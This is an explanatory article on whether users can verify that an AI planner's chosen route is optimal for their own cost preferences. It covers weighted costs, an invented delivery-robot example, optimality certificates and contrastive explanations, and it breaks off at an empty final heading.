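# Can people check whether an AI planner's choice is best for their own cost preferences?

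## What it means to check a plan against your own costs

An AI planner is a program that searches for a plan, a course of action that reaches a goal at the lowest cost, as its designers have defined cost. Route finders, delivery robots and scheduling systems all contain one. Most plans involve several costs. A delivery robot can save time by driving fast past obstacles, at some risk of hitting them, or by cutting through people's offices, at some loss of privacy. Somebody has to decide how much time saved would justify a given risk or loss of privacy before the planner can rank one plan above another.

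A planner's best plan may not be best for the person the robot serves if that person would have weighed the costs differently. Researchers in explainable planning, which tries to make a planner's choices understandable to users, have asked whether people can notice this. The closest test so far is a delivery-robot experiment that Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan reported in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020).

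### How several costs become one

An objective is something the planner should keep low, such as travel time or collisions. Sukkerd and colleagues call these "quality attributes" and point out that they are measured in different ways. Travel time has a standard unit, and collisions are countable events. Intrusiveness has no standard measure, so a designer has to make one up, for instance by grading each part of a building as public, semi-private or private.

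Two plans compared on three objectives often yield no winner, since one is faster and the other safer. To get a single ranking, the designer sets a price on one unit of each objective. The list of prices is a cost profile, and it turns any plan into one total:

C = Σ kᵢ × objectiveᵢ

Here kᵢ is the price of one unit of objective i, and the sum runs over all the objectives. Technical papers usually call these prices weights and the method "linear scalarization", which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as by far the most popular way of combining objectives in planning problems of this kind. Money makes the prices easy to grasp, though other units also work. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine, where the value of a plan is the expected number of kilos of each mineral times that day's price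 per kilo. Even small reductions in the risk of death have an official price, based on the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation set that value at $11.6 million in 2020, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) notes.

Only the ratios between the weights affect the choice of plan. Doubling every weight doubles every plan's total cost and leaves the ranking unchanged. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) builds this into its method for fitting weights. An objective that the designer leaves out effectively has a weight of zero.

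The amounts that go into the sum are often averages. A robot that passes an obstacle at full speed may or may not hit it, so the planner multiplies each possible number of collisions by its probability and adds up the results. Two cluttered stretches of corridor, each with a one in ten chance of a collision, give 0.2 expected collisions, which means that most runs have none and the long-term average is about one collision in every five runs. When outcomes are uncertain, the plan is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The planner calculates each objective step by step, adding the expected amount from the next action to the expected amount still to come from every situation that might follow, weighted by how likely each situation is.

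Because the total cost is a sum, a user can calculate its average by applying their prices directly to the average counts. At $50 a collision, 0.2 expected collisions cost $10, the same as pricing every run separately and averaging the results. This shortcut fails for a user whose dislike of collisions isn't proportional to their number, such as one who doesn't mind the first collision but would scrap the robot after the second.

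You can rule out some plans without knowing how much weight each objective carries. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, a route that takes ten seconds less than another, with the same number of collisions and intrusions, dominates it. A plan that no other plan dominates is Pareto-optimal. If every weight is above zero, the plan with the lowest weighted total is always Pareto-optimal, because any plan that dominated it would have an even lower total.

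A planner that puts the wrong weights on costs still returns a Pareto-optimal plan, so a user who checks it by looking for a plainly wasteful detour will not find one. The plan makes sense for some set of preferences, and the user has to work out whether those preferences are their own.

The reverse does not hold, because some Pareto-optimal plans are not the cheapest under any prices, as *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) notes. *Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty* (Whiteson and Roijers, 2016) gives a small example with three mining plans, which yield 3 units of one mineral and none of the other, the opposite, or 1 unit of each. None dominates another. But if the weights on the two minerals add up to one, the better of the two specialised plans always scores at least 1.5, and the mixed plan always scores 1. A mine owner who still wants the mixed plan, perhaps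 to keep two kinds of client happy, has a preference that no set of prices can reproduce, so a cost profile is the wrong thing to check the plan against. What follows assumes that the user's preferences do fit a cost profile.

### Route A

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A robot has to carry a parcel across an office building. It proposes Route A, which takes 300 seconds, has 0.2 expected collisions and crosses 4 private areas. The user's prices are $1 a second, $50 a collision and $20 a private area. The robot's designers gave it prices of $1, $500 and $10 for the same three things.

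| Objective | Route A | User's price | Cost to the user | Robot's price | Cost as the robot counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time (seconds) | 300 | $1 | $300 | $1 | $300 |
| Expected collisions | 0.2 | $50 | $10 | $500 | $100 |
| Private areas crossed | 4 | $20 | $80 | $10 | $40 |
| Total | | | $390 | | $440 |

The problem is that the robot's prices trade one objective for another at different rates from the user's. The gap between $390 and $440 doesn't show this by itself. If the robot's prices had been $2, $100 and $40, it would have counted $780 for Route A but still ranked every route in the building exactly as the user does. By the user's standards, the robot is too willing to enter private areas, because the user would accept up to 20 extra seconds to keep it out of one and the robot would accept only 10. It is also too cautious around obstacles, because it would give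 up 50 seconds to remove 0.1 expected collisions and the user would give up only 5.

Now suppose the building has a detour that avoids all four private areas and has the same expected collisions as Route A. Avoiding those areas is worth $80 to the user but only $40 in the robot's calculation. If the detour adds more than 40 but less than 80 seconds, the robot will still choose Route A, even though the detour costs the user less.

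A plan is optimal under a given cost profile if no other available plan has a lower total cost. A case is aligned when the proposed plan is optimal under the user's cost profile, and misaligned when it is not. These terms describe the proposed plan, so a robot with the wrong cost profile can still produce an aligned case. For example, if the robot proposes Route A and no other route through the building has a lower total cost under the user's profile, the case is aligned.

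### Three questions about one plan

"Is this a good plan?" can mean at least three things: does the plan reach the goal, what does it cost me, and would any available alternative cost me less?

To answer the first, the user can follow Route A on the map and see whether it ends at the right door without passing through a wall. (With a policy there are more branches to follow, but the job is of the same kind.)

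The second takes only arithmetic: 300 + 10 + 80 = 390. The user needs the three amounts and their own prices, not the robot's. The total will be wrong if any of the robot's estimates is wrong, such as its figure for collisions. Otherwise the calculation is easy. Sukkerd and colleagues used the same sum to screen participants, excluding those who could not give a reasonable total.

The third question is about every other route. Route A is optimal for the user only if

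C(Route A) ≤ C(p) for every available plan p,

with all totals at the user's prices. The left-hand side is $390. The right-hand side depends on routes that the robot has not shown. The user's sum would come to $390 if Route A were the cheapest of forty routes, and it would come to $390 if the other thirty-nine were all cheaper. More careful arithmetic on Route A does not help.

Learning the robot's prices as well helps the user surprisingly little. Suppose the user knows them and trusts that the robot has searched perfectly, so that no route in the building costs less than $440 at the robot's prices. The user's price for a collision is a tenth of the robot's, and the user's prices for the other two objectives are at least as high as the robot's, so no route can cost the user less than a tenth of $440, or $44. Route A costs the user $390, and the best route for the user could cost anywhere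 from $44 to $390. The user therefore still cannot tell whether to accept Route A.

### Where the robot's prices come from

The cost weights in a planner are often defaults. OpenTripPlanner's *Route Request*, a settings page for a public-transport planner, lists a multiplier of 2.0 for walking (a minute on foot counts as much as two minutes aboard), a multiplier of 1.0 for waiting, and a fixed cost of 600 for boarding a vehicle. A passenger with a bad knee or a love of walking would choose other numbers, but users may not know about these weights. In the forum thread *Increase in Travel Time upon adding additional Transit Line*, Jamie passed on a correction from Andrew Byrd, one of the developers, that the software minimises a combined cost and that it is a mistake to assume it returns the fastest path.

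Defaults also change between versions. In Nav2, a navigation package for robots, the default cost of a collision is 10,000 in an older release, according to ROS's *nav2 mppi controller* page, and 100,000 in the development code. These penalties have no unit, so only their size relative to the other terms matters. Two weights for keeping clear of obstacles, 1.5 and 20, are the same in both versions, so the collision cost is ten times larger relative to them in the development code.

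Expert designers can also miss what their cost weights imply, even when they choose them for the task at hand. Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions (cost functions with the sign reversed) for self-driving cars. Of the nine that allowed the comparison, seven scored a drive that ends in a crash halfway above staying parked. All eight research groups that described their process had adjusted the weights by trial and error until the car's behaviour satisfied them. These were research systems, one of them presented as a racing game, and low collision penalties can make early learning easier, so the result does not apply directly to cars on the road.

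The designer's task is harder when the preferences belong to someone else, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes as the typical situation in practice. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 trained practitioners a simulated lunar lander with eight weights and asked them to set the weights to match the preferences of an expert, whose choices they could see in 15 pairs of video clips. Five practitioners could see only how their weights scored each clip. They adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, and landers trained on the results touched down on the pad in 20% of trials. The other six also saw a running score of their agreement with the expert, and their landers succeeded in 63% of trials. The groups were small, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but 20% is a low success rate after about 50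 attempts by people with advanced degrees in the subject.

A robot can also learn its prices from the user. In Shi and Knox's method, the program asks "would you rather" questions about pairs of outcomes, and each answer rules out the price lists inconsistent with it. A limited number of questions leaves a range of possible prices. Suppose a second is priced at $1, and the user tells the robot they would accept 8 extra seconds to avoid one private area. The price of a private area is then somewhere above $8, which fits both the robot's $10 and the user's $20. More questions would narrow the range, as long as the user answers consistently and the robot asks about the right objectives. But Knox and colleagues argue that there is no obvious way to verify the result from outside without already knowing the preferences the program was supposed to learn.

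A user's preferences can also change. Someone who charges $20 for a private area at noon may charge nothing at midnight, when the offices are empty, and Route A then costs $310. Sukkerd and colleagues call potential misalignment between planner and user inevitable because preferences change and preference learning has limits. That seems right for any robot that serves more than a few people with one price list. How often it leads to a misaligned plan depends on which routes the building has.

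### Two ways to be wrong

A user deciding whether to approve Route A can err by accepting a misaligned plan or by rejecting an aligned one. Suppose a detour adds 60 seconds, avoids all four private areas, and costs the user $370. Accepting Route A then wastes $20 on every delivery until someone notices. If Route A is instead the user's best route, rejecting it gains nothing, because any substitute costs at least $390 and the user has spent time looking for it. The first error tends to go unnoticed because the parcel arrives and the user never sees the better route. The second creates extra work that the user can see, though they may blame it on a bad robot.

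Avoiding one of these errors can also lead to more of the other. Someone who accepts every plan never rejects an aligned one but also accepts every misaligned one, and someone who rejects every plan does the reverse. In a test where half the cases are misaligned, as in the delivery-robot experiment, both would score 50% without checking anything, so an overall accuracy figure is hard to interpret without separate figures for aligned and misaligned cases.

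## Why it is harder to check that nothing is cheaper than to check that a plan works

Following Route A to the end proves that it works, but not that no other route is cheaper, because that depends on every other route in the building.

A single cheaper route can still refute the claim that nothing is cheaper, as the $370 detour did for Route A, but costlier routes do very little to prove it. Suppose the building has forty routes and the robot shows the user ten others, all costlier than Route A. Any of the twenty-nine unseen routes might be cheaper. Even if the robot picks its ten at random, and exactly one of the other thirty-nine routes is cheaper, the ten will miss it 74% of the time. If the robot picks its examples some other way, they could miss it every time.

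Circuit designers have the same problem. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026), a single-author preprint, reviews published circuits for one step of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Re-running a 108-gate circuit to confirm that it works takes 17.5 millionths of a second. Since 2001, researchers have published nine gate counts for this step, and the best has fallen from 108 to 88. Nobody has published a proof that 87 gates are too few. The only lower bound is 32, which comes from simple counting, so 88 may be the minimum or far above it.

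### Counting the routes in a grid

The obvious way to prove that nothing is cheaper is to calculate the cost of every alternative. Suppose you want the cheapest route across a street grid ten blocks wide and ten blocks high, from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, going only right or up. Every route is 20 blocks long and 10 of those blocks go right, so there are 184,756 routes, the number of ways to choose 10 things out of 20. At one route per second, calculating all their costs would take just over two days without a break. A grid twenty blocks wide and twenty high has about 138 billion routes, which would take more than 4,000 years at the same rate.

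Real walkers can also go left or down. If the ten-by-ten grid allows those moves, and the only rule is that a route can't visit the same corner twice, the number of routes rises to about 1.6 × 10²⁴.

The grid has only 121 corners and 220 stretches of street between them. There are enormously many routes because the same stretches can be combined in different ways. A proof that deals with each stretch once can avoid checking the combinations.

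### A proof that covers every route

This map has four places, S (the start), A, B and T (the target), and five one-way links. S to A costs 2, S to B costs 5, A to B costs 1, A to T costs 6 and B to T costs 2. The route S-A-B-T costs 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.

Each place now gets a label: 0 for S, 2 for A, 3 for B and 5 for T. On every link, the label at the end must be no higher than the label at the beginning plus the cost of the link. If it were higher, the link would provide a way to reach that place for less than its label.

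| Link | Label at the beginning + cost | Label at the end | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 | 0 |
| S to B | 0 + 5 = 5 | 3 | 2 |
| A to B | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A to T | 2 + 6 = 8 | 5 | 3 |
| B to T | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 | 0 |

All five links pass. Now follow any route from S to T. The label is 0 at the start and 5 at the end, and on each link it rises by no more than the cost of that link. The links on the route must therefore cost at least 5 in total. Nothing in this argument depends on which route you followed, so it holds for all of them, and S-A-B-T, which costs exactly 5, is optimal. In symbols, if y is the label and c the cost,

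y(v) ≤ y(u) + c(u,v) for every link from u to v,

and adding these up along a route gives a total cost of at least y(T) − y(S) = 5.

The last column of the table shows how much more the other routes cost. Every route costs 5 plus the total left over on its links, so S-B-T costs 7 and S-A-T costs 8.

You don't have to trust whoever wrote the labels, because labels that overstate the minimum cost fail the test. If someone changes the label on T to 6 to claim that every route costs at least 6, the link from B to T fails, because 3 + 2 is only 5. Raising B to 4 repairs that link but breaks the one from A to B, and raising A to 3 to fix that breaks the one from S to A. Labels that are too low pass, but they give a weaker lower bound. If every label is 0, the test shows only that no route costs less than 0.

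Labels like these are a simple optimality certificate, extra data that lets a checker confirm, without repeating the search, that no cheaper plan exists. On the ten-by-ten grid with one-way streets, the checker makes 220 comparisons instead of adding up the cost of each of 184,756 routes. With two-way streets, there are 1.6 × 10²⁴ routes, and the checker needs only 440 comparisons.

### When outcomes are uncertain

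The same kind of proof works for a policy, whose cost is an average. It is easiest to count from the other end, so that each situation s gets a number V(s) for the cost still to come. The conditions are

V(goal) = 0, and

V(s) ≤ C(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every situation s short of the goal and every action a available there.

C(s,a) is the cost of taking action a in situation s, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that s′ comes next. If both conditions hold, every policy that is certain to reach the goal has an expected cost of at least V(start).

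This follows from applying the inequality repeatedly, beginning at the start. V(start) is at most the cost of the first action plus the average V of the situation that follows. The same bound applies to that situation and each later one, so V(start) is at most the expected cost of the first n actions plus the average V of wherever the robot is after them. If the robot is certain to reach the goal eventually, it has almost certainly arrived when n is large, and V is zero at the goal. The average V therefore shrinks to zero as long as the values of V have a ceiling, which they do if the number of situations is finite, and only the expected cost is left.

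For example, a robot can try to cross a crowded lobby, which costs 4 per attempt, works half the time and otherwise leaves it where it started, or it can take a service corridor, which costs 9 and always works. Suppose V(start) is 8. The lobby gives 4 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 8 = 8, which equals V(start), and the corridor gives 9 + 0 = 9, which is more than V(start), so both pass. This means no policy can average less than 8, including mixed ones such as trying the lobby twice and then taking the corridor. Trying the lobby until it works averages exactly 8, so it is optimal.

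Half of the runs under this policy cost 4, which is below the bound, and a quarter cost 12 or more, which is worse than the corridor. Neither kind of run is evidence against the policy or the proof, because the policy and the proof both concern the average cost. Even if a user watches the robot fail three times in the lobby, that doesn't show the policy was the wrong choice. To show that, the user would need another policy with a lower average cost, so uncertainty makes it harder to refute the claim that a policy is best, as well as to prove it.

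The condition that the policy must be certain to reach the goal is necessary. Suppose the robot can also stay where it is for free. That action passes the test, since 8 ≤ 0 + 8, yet a robot that never leaves has a total cost of 0. *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies* (Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2024) handles this by defining the expected cost of any policy that might never reach the goal as infinite.

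### A proof holds only for its own prices

Suppose the costs on the four-place map are seconds, priced at $1 each, and the robot puts no price on privacy. The link from A to B runs through a private office, which the user would pay $4 to avoid. At the user's prices, S-A-B-T costs $9, S-A-T costs $8 and S-B-T costs $7. The robot's route, S-A-B-T, is the worst of the three for this user. The proof that it is the cheapest is still correct, because no route costs less than $5 at the robot's prices.

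A proof that is useful to the user needs new labels. The labels 0 for S, 2 for A, 5 for B and 7 for T pass all five tests at the user's prices, which proves that S-B-T is optimal at those prices. Finding these labels takes a new search with those prices.

In this example, the user's price for each link is at least as high as the robot's, so the robot's labels still pass the test and give a floor: every route costs the user at least $5. The proposed route costs $9, so a cheaper one may still exist. Where the user's prices are lower than the robot's, the labels can fail the test. They then have to be scaled down to give a valid floor, which for Route A is only the $44 found earlier.

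A planner could instead write a separate set of labels for each objective, one for seconds and one for private areas. Any user could multiply each set by their own price and add the results. The combined labels would pass at any prices, because the sum of two true inequalities is true. But the resulting bound combines the fewest seconds on any route with the fewest private areas on any route, and there may be no single route that has both. On the four-place map, the fastest route takes 5 seconds and some routes cross no private area, so the bound is $5, but the user's best route costs $7.

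### Descriptions too short to label

Labelling works well if someone can list all the places. Planners often start from a much shorter description, which lists facts that can be true or false and actions that change them. Thirty doors, each open or closed, make more than a billion situations, and a table with a label for each is too long to be useful.

Steinmetz and colleagues summarise how hard such problems are. If the situations are listed one by one, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a plan or policy exists. This means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the list's length. With the short description, the same question is PSPACE-complete when actions have certain outcomes, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst cases. When outcomes are uncertain, it is EXP-complete, and some cases provably take exponential time. Both results concern only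 whether any plan exists, not which plan is cheapest. They describe worst cases, and planners do solve many large problems.

A user might prefer to set caps, such as "no more than so many seconds and no more than so many collisions," instead of naming prices, but caps make the problem harder. Steinmetz and colleagues note that deciding whether any fixed plan can meet such limits is NP-complete, even if every situation is on the list. This puts it in a large group of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. With a cost profile, there is only one total to keep low, and one set of labels is enough.

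### Planners that write their own proofs

A planner that searches correctly needs no certificate, but users can't easily tell whether it does. Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026), in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, point out that published theorems may be wrong and well-known planners may contain bugs, so they formally verify a planner. Other researchers leave the planner unverified and have it write a certificate with each answer, which a separate program checks.

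In *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023) tried two kinds of certificate for problems where each action has only one possible outcome. One uses existing tools for proving that a problem has no solution. If the planner's plan costs 30, you forbid any plan that costs 30 or more and ask for a proof that no plan remains. Proving this can be far harder than finding the plan. In their example, a planner has to turn on n lights with n switches and finds the best plan after examining n situations. The proof that nothing cheaper exists must cover 2ⁿ − 1 − n situations, which is more than a billion for 30 lights.

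Their other kind of certificate records the planner's reasoning as a chain of lower bounds. Suppose only two actions are possible in a situation. One costs 6 and leaves at least 2 more to reach the goal, and the other costs 4 and leaves at least 5 more. Reaching the goal then costs at least 8, the smaller of 6 + 2 and 4 + 5. The certificate repeats steps like this, each covering a whole group of situations, until it has a lower bound for the starting situation.

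They tested this on 1,827 standard competition problems. A planner that searches without estimating the remaining distance solved 700 of them and wrote certificates for 620. Helve, an independent checking program, confirmed 607. With hmax, a rule that estimates the remaining distance, the planner solved 793, wrote 652 certificates and had 558 confirmed. Helve rejected no certificates, but it ran out of time or memory on the ones it didn't confirm. About 30% of the problems solved with hmax therefore had no confirmed proof. Writing certificates made the planners about ten times slower on average, and Helve was given four hours per certificate, compared with 30 minutes for the planner.

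Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, designed a more general format. To show that no plan costs less than B, the planner supplies a property that a situation and the cost of reaching it can have together, along with three proofs:

- the starting situation has the property at cost 0
- no action leads from a case that has the property to one that lacks it
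- no goal situation has the property at a cost below B

On the four-place map, the property would be "the cost so far is at least the label of this place". It holds at S, every link preserves it, and it fails at T for any cost below 5. A short formula can describe a property of billions of situations, so the certificate doesn't always need a table. But the certificate can still get long with A*, the standard search method for optimal planning, because the property includes every situation the search has expanded. The formula for estimating distances covers the rest.

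Three programs share the checking. A plan validator follows the plan and adds up its cost, a verifier checks that the formulas describe the original problem, and VeriPB, an existing proof checker, checks the three proofs. Dold and colleagues calculate that writing such certificates slows A* with suitable estimates by no more than a constant factor, though this kind of calculation doesn't show how large the factor is. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, a formalisation for the Isabelle proof assistant written mostly by language models, contains a machine-checked proof that a valid certificate rules out cheaper plans.

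More measurements come from outside planning. Pandey certified 121 claims about small circuits, 111 with a checked proof and 10 by simple counting, and none turned out to be wrong. The median proof was 1.1 megabytes, the largest was 301, and checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that proofs exposed nine false claims of optimality, spread over four problems, by the commercial optimisation program Gurobi, and four wrong results from another solver, Exact SCIP. Writing the proofs added 10.7% to the running time in the median case, but checking them took almost six times as long as solving.

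So checking a certificate can take longer than finding the answer. But the check doesn't rely on the program that did the search, and that independence is probably worth the extra time, given the false claims by commercial-grade software.

One proof can also cover a whole family of problems. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a formula h that estimates the remaining distance to the goal. It also writes a proof that h is zero at the goal and that h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) for every action a that leads from s to s′. These are the conditions on V without the averaging. Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, accepts or rejects the proof. A search that uses an accepted formula returns optimal plans for every problem in the family that meets the formula's stated assumptions. Writing the formula and proof cost an average of $17.30 per family.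 The resulting planner solved 348 of 1,170 test problems, while Scorpion, a leading planner without such proofs, solved 272. But every action in these problems costs 1, and the system does not yet support other action costs, so it can't represent the preferences of a user who cares more about avoiding collisions than saving time.

### What a person can check by hand

A person can check a cheaper alternative with one sum, and can check a map of five links with five comparisons. Some larger problems also have a short argument that no plan is cheaper. One of the LeanPlan formulas is for lifts, and you can apply it yourself. Suppose three people, on floors 2, 3 and 4, are waiting to go to floor 1, and the lift is on floor 5. Each person has to get in and get out, which takes 6 actions in total. The lift also has to reach floors 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each move reaches only one of them, so it needs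 at least 4 moves. Every plan therefore takes at least 10 actions, and collecting everyone on the way down takes exactly 10.

Most buildings don't allow such a neat argument, and a megabyte of proof is too long for a person to check by hand. A program has to check it, and the user has to trust that program. Pereira and colleagues list the parts of their system that no proof covers, including Lean's own checker and compiler and the code that reads in the problem. Many people use and test these programs for other purposes, so relying on them is better than relying on one robot's search.

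The model is harder to trust, because a certificate covers only the routes in it. If someone opens a new door between S and T and nobody adds it to the map, the old labels still pass every test. *RPX* (2026) describes a checker for rewritten optimisation problems that has the same limit. It certifies how two numerical models are related, but someone must separately check that they match what a person asked for in plain language. Pereira and colleagues found a modelling error in one competition problem, where a tile was listed as clear although a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could drive onto the same tile. A planner could have produced a valid proof that a plan relying on this error was the shortest.

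The user may know the building well enough to spot a missing door or an office wrongly marked as public. They can also read the price list, which for Route A has only three numbers. If the list has $10 for a private area and the user would have written $20, no proof checker will detect the difference, because it takes the prices as given.

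## How a planner chooses which alternatives to show

A robot that doesn't know the user's cost preferences can still show them some other routes and let them calculate what each would cost them. It can't show every route, so its designers need a rule for picking a few. The rule matters because the user can compare Route A only with the routes they see.

Sukkerd and colleagues worked out such a rule for their delivery-robot experiment. *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2018), an earlier workshop paper, describes a robot that justifies its plan in words by explaining what it traded away. Researchers call this kind of justification a contrastive explanation because it gives the reason for choosing one plan over a particular alternative. The 2020 paper adds a full method for calculating the alternatives.

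### One alternative for each objective

The method starts from the robot's best plan at the robot's own prices. Here that is Route A, with 300 seconds, 0.2 expected collisions and 4 private areas. The planner then takes the objectives one at a time. For travel time, it sets a target below 300 seconds, say 240, and looks for the plan that meets the target at the lowest cost in collisions and privacy. Suppose it finds Route B, which takes 240 seconds, has 0.3 expected collisions and crosses 10 private areas. (Route B is invented, like Route A.)

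The planner repeats this for collisions and private areas. If no plan improves an objective, the explanation states that the proposed plan already has the best possible value for that objective. A robot with three objectives therefore shows at most three alternatives, and participants in the experiment saw between one and three.

While it looks for a faster route, the planner keeps its usual prices for collisions and private areas but cuts the price of a second to almost nothing. If i is the objective to improve, the cost becomes

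C⁽ⁱ⁾ = Σ kⱼ × objectiveⱼ + kᵢ′ × objectiveᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other objectives j, and kᵢ′ is much smaller than the usual price kᵢ. The low price stops the planner from accepting extra collisions just to go faster than the target. It isn't zero, because two routes might meet the target with the same collisions and private areas, and the planner should then return the faster one. Otherwise it could show a plan that another plan dominates, and such a plan would say little about the robot's priorities, since nobody would want it.

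### The constrained problem

The planner works with numbers x(s,a) instead of listing policies and testing them against the target. Each x(s,a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in situation s before it reaches the goal, and together these numbers form an occupation measure. In the lobby example, each attempt to cross works half the time, so a robot that keeps trying makes 2 attempts on average, and x(start, lobby) = 2. At a cost of 4 per attempt, the expected total is 8, the same as before. To get the expected total for any objective, you multiply each x by the amount that one such action adds, and sum the results.

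The planner chooses the numbers x that

minimise Σ x(s,a) C⁽ⁱ⁾(s,a)

under these conditions:

- out(s) − in(s) = 0 for every situation s except the start and the goal
- out(start) − in(start) = 1, and in(goal) = 1
- x(s,a) ≥ 0
- x(s,a) ≤ X × Δ(s,a), where each Δ(s,a) is either 0 or 1
- Σ Δ(s,a) ≤ 1 over the actions a in each situation s
- Σ x(s,a) objectiveᵢ(s,a) ≤ θᵢ

in(s) is the expected number of times the robot arrives in situation s, and out(s) is the expected number of times it acts there. The first two conditions require the robot to leave every situation as often as it arrives, except that it begins at the start without having arrived and stops at the goal. In the lobby, the robot acts at the start twice on average and falls back there once, so out(s) − in(s) = 2 − 1 = 1 at the start. The last condition sets the target, where θᵢ is the upper bound on objective i, such as 240 seconds.

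The Δs are binary variables that work as switches, and X is a constant at least as large as any x can be. An action whose switch is 0 must have x = 0, so the robot never takes it. Only one switch per situation can be 1, which leaves the robot one action in each. Sukkerd and colleagues adapted this technique from *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* (2005), where Dolgov and Durfee observe that earlier methods for capped problems like this could find only randomised policies.

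Without the switches, the planner could meet a target of 270 seconds on average by tossing a coin between Route A and Route B, even though neither route takes 270 seconds. Sukkerd and colleagues rule such plans out because the robot carries out its plan only once and a coin toss is harder to describe. A user with a price list loses nothing by this, because the expected cost of a coin toss lies between the costs of the two routes. If the toss beats Route A, Route B does too.

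The switches make the planner's problem harder. The other conditions form a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, but adding the switches brings back the hard problem of finding a fixed plan under a cap. An approximate answer may be enough, because any route with a lower cost to the user than Route A is a reason to reject Route A, even if a slightly better one exists. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) presents a polynomial-time algorithm that finds near-optimal policies that don't use randomisation, for costs that can be computed recursively.

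### How much improvement to ask for

If the planner searches for a route just one second faster than Route A, it may find one that takes 299 seconds and is otherwise almost the same. Garlan (2021) notes in slides about the project, *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, that alternatives with very similar values don't show the tradeoffs well. But if the planner searches for a route that takes 200 seconds or less and the fastest takes 240, it finds nothing.

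Sukkerd and colleagues deal with this by making the target a soft constraint. An alternative may miss the target, but the planner adds a penalty φ(v) to its cost, where v is the size of the miss. The last condition in the list becomes

Σ x(s,a) objectiveᵢ(s,a) ≤ Dᵢ, and

Σ x(s,a) objectiveᵢ(s,a) − v ≤ θᵢ, with v ≥ 0.

Dᵢ is the proposed plan's own value, so no alternative can take longer than Route A's 300 seconds. If the target is 200 seconds, Route B exceeds it by 40 seconds, and the planner penalizes it for those 40 seconds.

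The penalty has to be large enough to rule out Route A, which these conditions also allow even though it misses the target by 100 seconds. At the robot's prices, collisions and private areas cost $140 on Route A and $250 on Route B, but Route B comes 60 seconds closer to the target. If the penalty is below about $1.83 per missing second ($110 divided by 60), Route A has the lower total cost, and the planner returns it as the alternative to itself. The penalty must in any case be higher than the robot's usual price of about $1 a second, because at that price no faster route was worth taking.

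Sukkerd and colleagues say that a designer has to tune the penalty, and they suggest curved penalties, such as a quadratic one, that weight large misses more heavily. They leave the choice of penalty and target open but say that a target could come from a user's question.

### What the user reads

The planner puts its results into a fixed sentence pattern. The explanation lists what the robot could improve and by how much, shows the plan that would do it, and lists what would get worse and by how much. It ends by stating that the robot rejected this plan because the improvement "is not worth" the deterioration. For Route B, the user would see the route on a map and read that it would save 60 seconds, but that the robot rejected it because the saving is not worth 0.1 more expected collisions and crossing 6 more private areas.

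The method puts times and collisions into the sentence unchanged. For intrusiveness, it counts locations by grade, because a total of made-up penalty points would mean nothing to a reader. The sentence might describe the robot as non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two. The filled-in example in Garlan's slides replaces the counts with one label for each route, "somewhat intrusive" for the proposed plan and "very intrusive" for the faster one. Labels are much less useful than counts, which a user can multiply by their own penalty for each grade.

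The phrase "not worth" reflects the robot's prices. At those prices, Route B saves $60 of time but adds $50 for collisions and $60 for private areas. The explanation doesn't mention these amounts, and the slides mark the robot's cost profile as hidden from participants. The user has to redo the sum with their own prices. For our user, Route B saves $60 of time but adds $5 for collisions and $120 for private areas. Route B therefore costs $455 and Route A $390, so the user agrees with the robot that Route A is better than Route B.

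Route A is not the best route for a colleague who charges only $5 for a private area. Compared with Route A, Route B saves this person $60 but adds $5 for collisions and $30 for private areas, so Route B costs them $305 and Route A costs them $330.

### The route the robot leaves out

Another invented route to the building, Route D, is as fast as Route B and crosses only 4 private areas, but it has 0.8 expected collisions.

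| Route | Seconds | Expected collisions | Private areas | Cost to the user | Cost as the robot counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0.2 | 4 | $390 | $440 |
| B | 240 | 0.3 | 10 | $455 | $490 |
| D | 240 | 0.8 | 4 | $360 | $680 |

Suppose that no route has fewer collisions or private areas than Route A. The robot then shows Route B as the faster alternative and reports that collisions and private areas are already as low as they can be. The user calculates that Route B would cost them $455 and wrongly concludes that Route A is best, when Route D would save them $30.

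The robot never shows Route D because, at the robot's prices, Route B is the better of the two fast routes. Route B has 0.5 fewer collisions than Route D but crosses 6 more private areas. The robot counts the extra collisions as a $250 cost and the extra private areas as a $60 cost. The user would count them as $25 and $120, and so would prefer Route D. The robot used the same prices to choose its proposal and the alternative, and both choices were wrong for the user, so the comparison with Route B is a much weaker check than it looks.

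A different time target would not help, because Routes B and D take the same time. Any time limit that allows one also allows the other, and a soft constraint penalizes them equally. The other two searches can't find Route D either, since it has more collisions than Route A and the same number of private areas.

The colleague is better off, but still doesn't see all the alternatives. Route B was enough to show them that Route A wasn't their best route, but Route D would cost them $300, which is $5 less than Route B.

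### When the nearest alternative hides a better one

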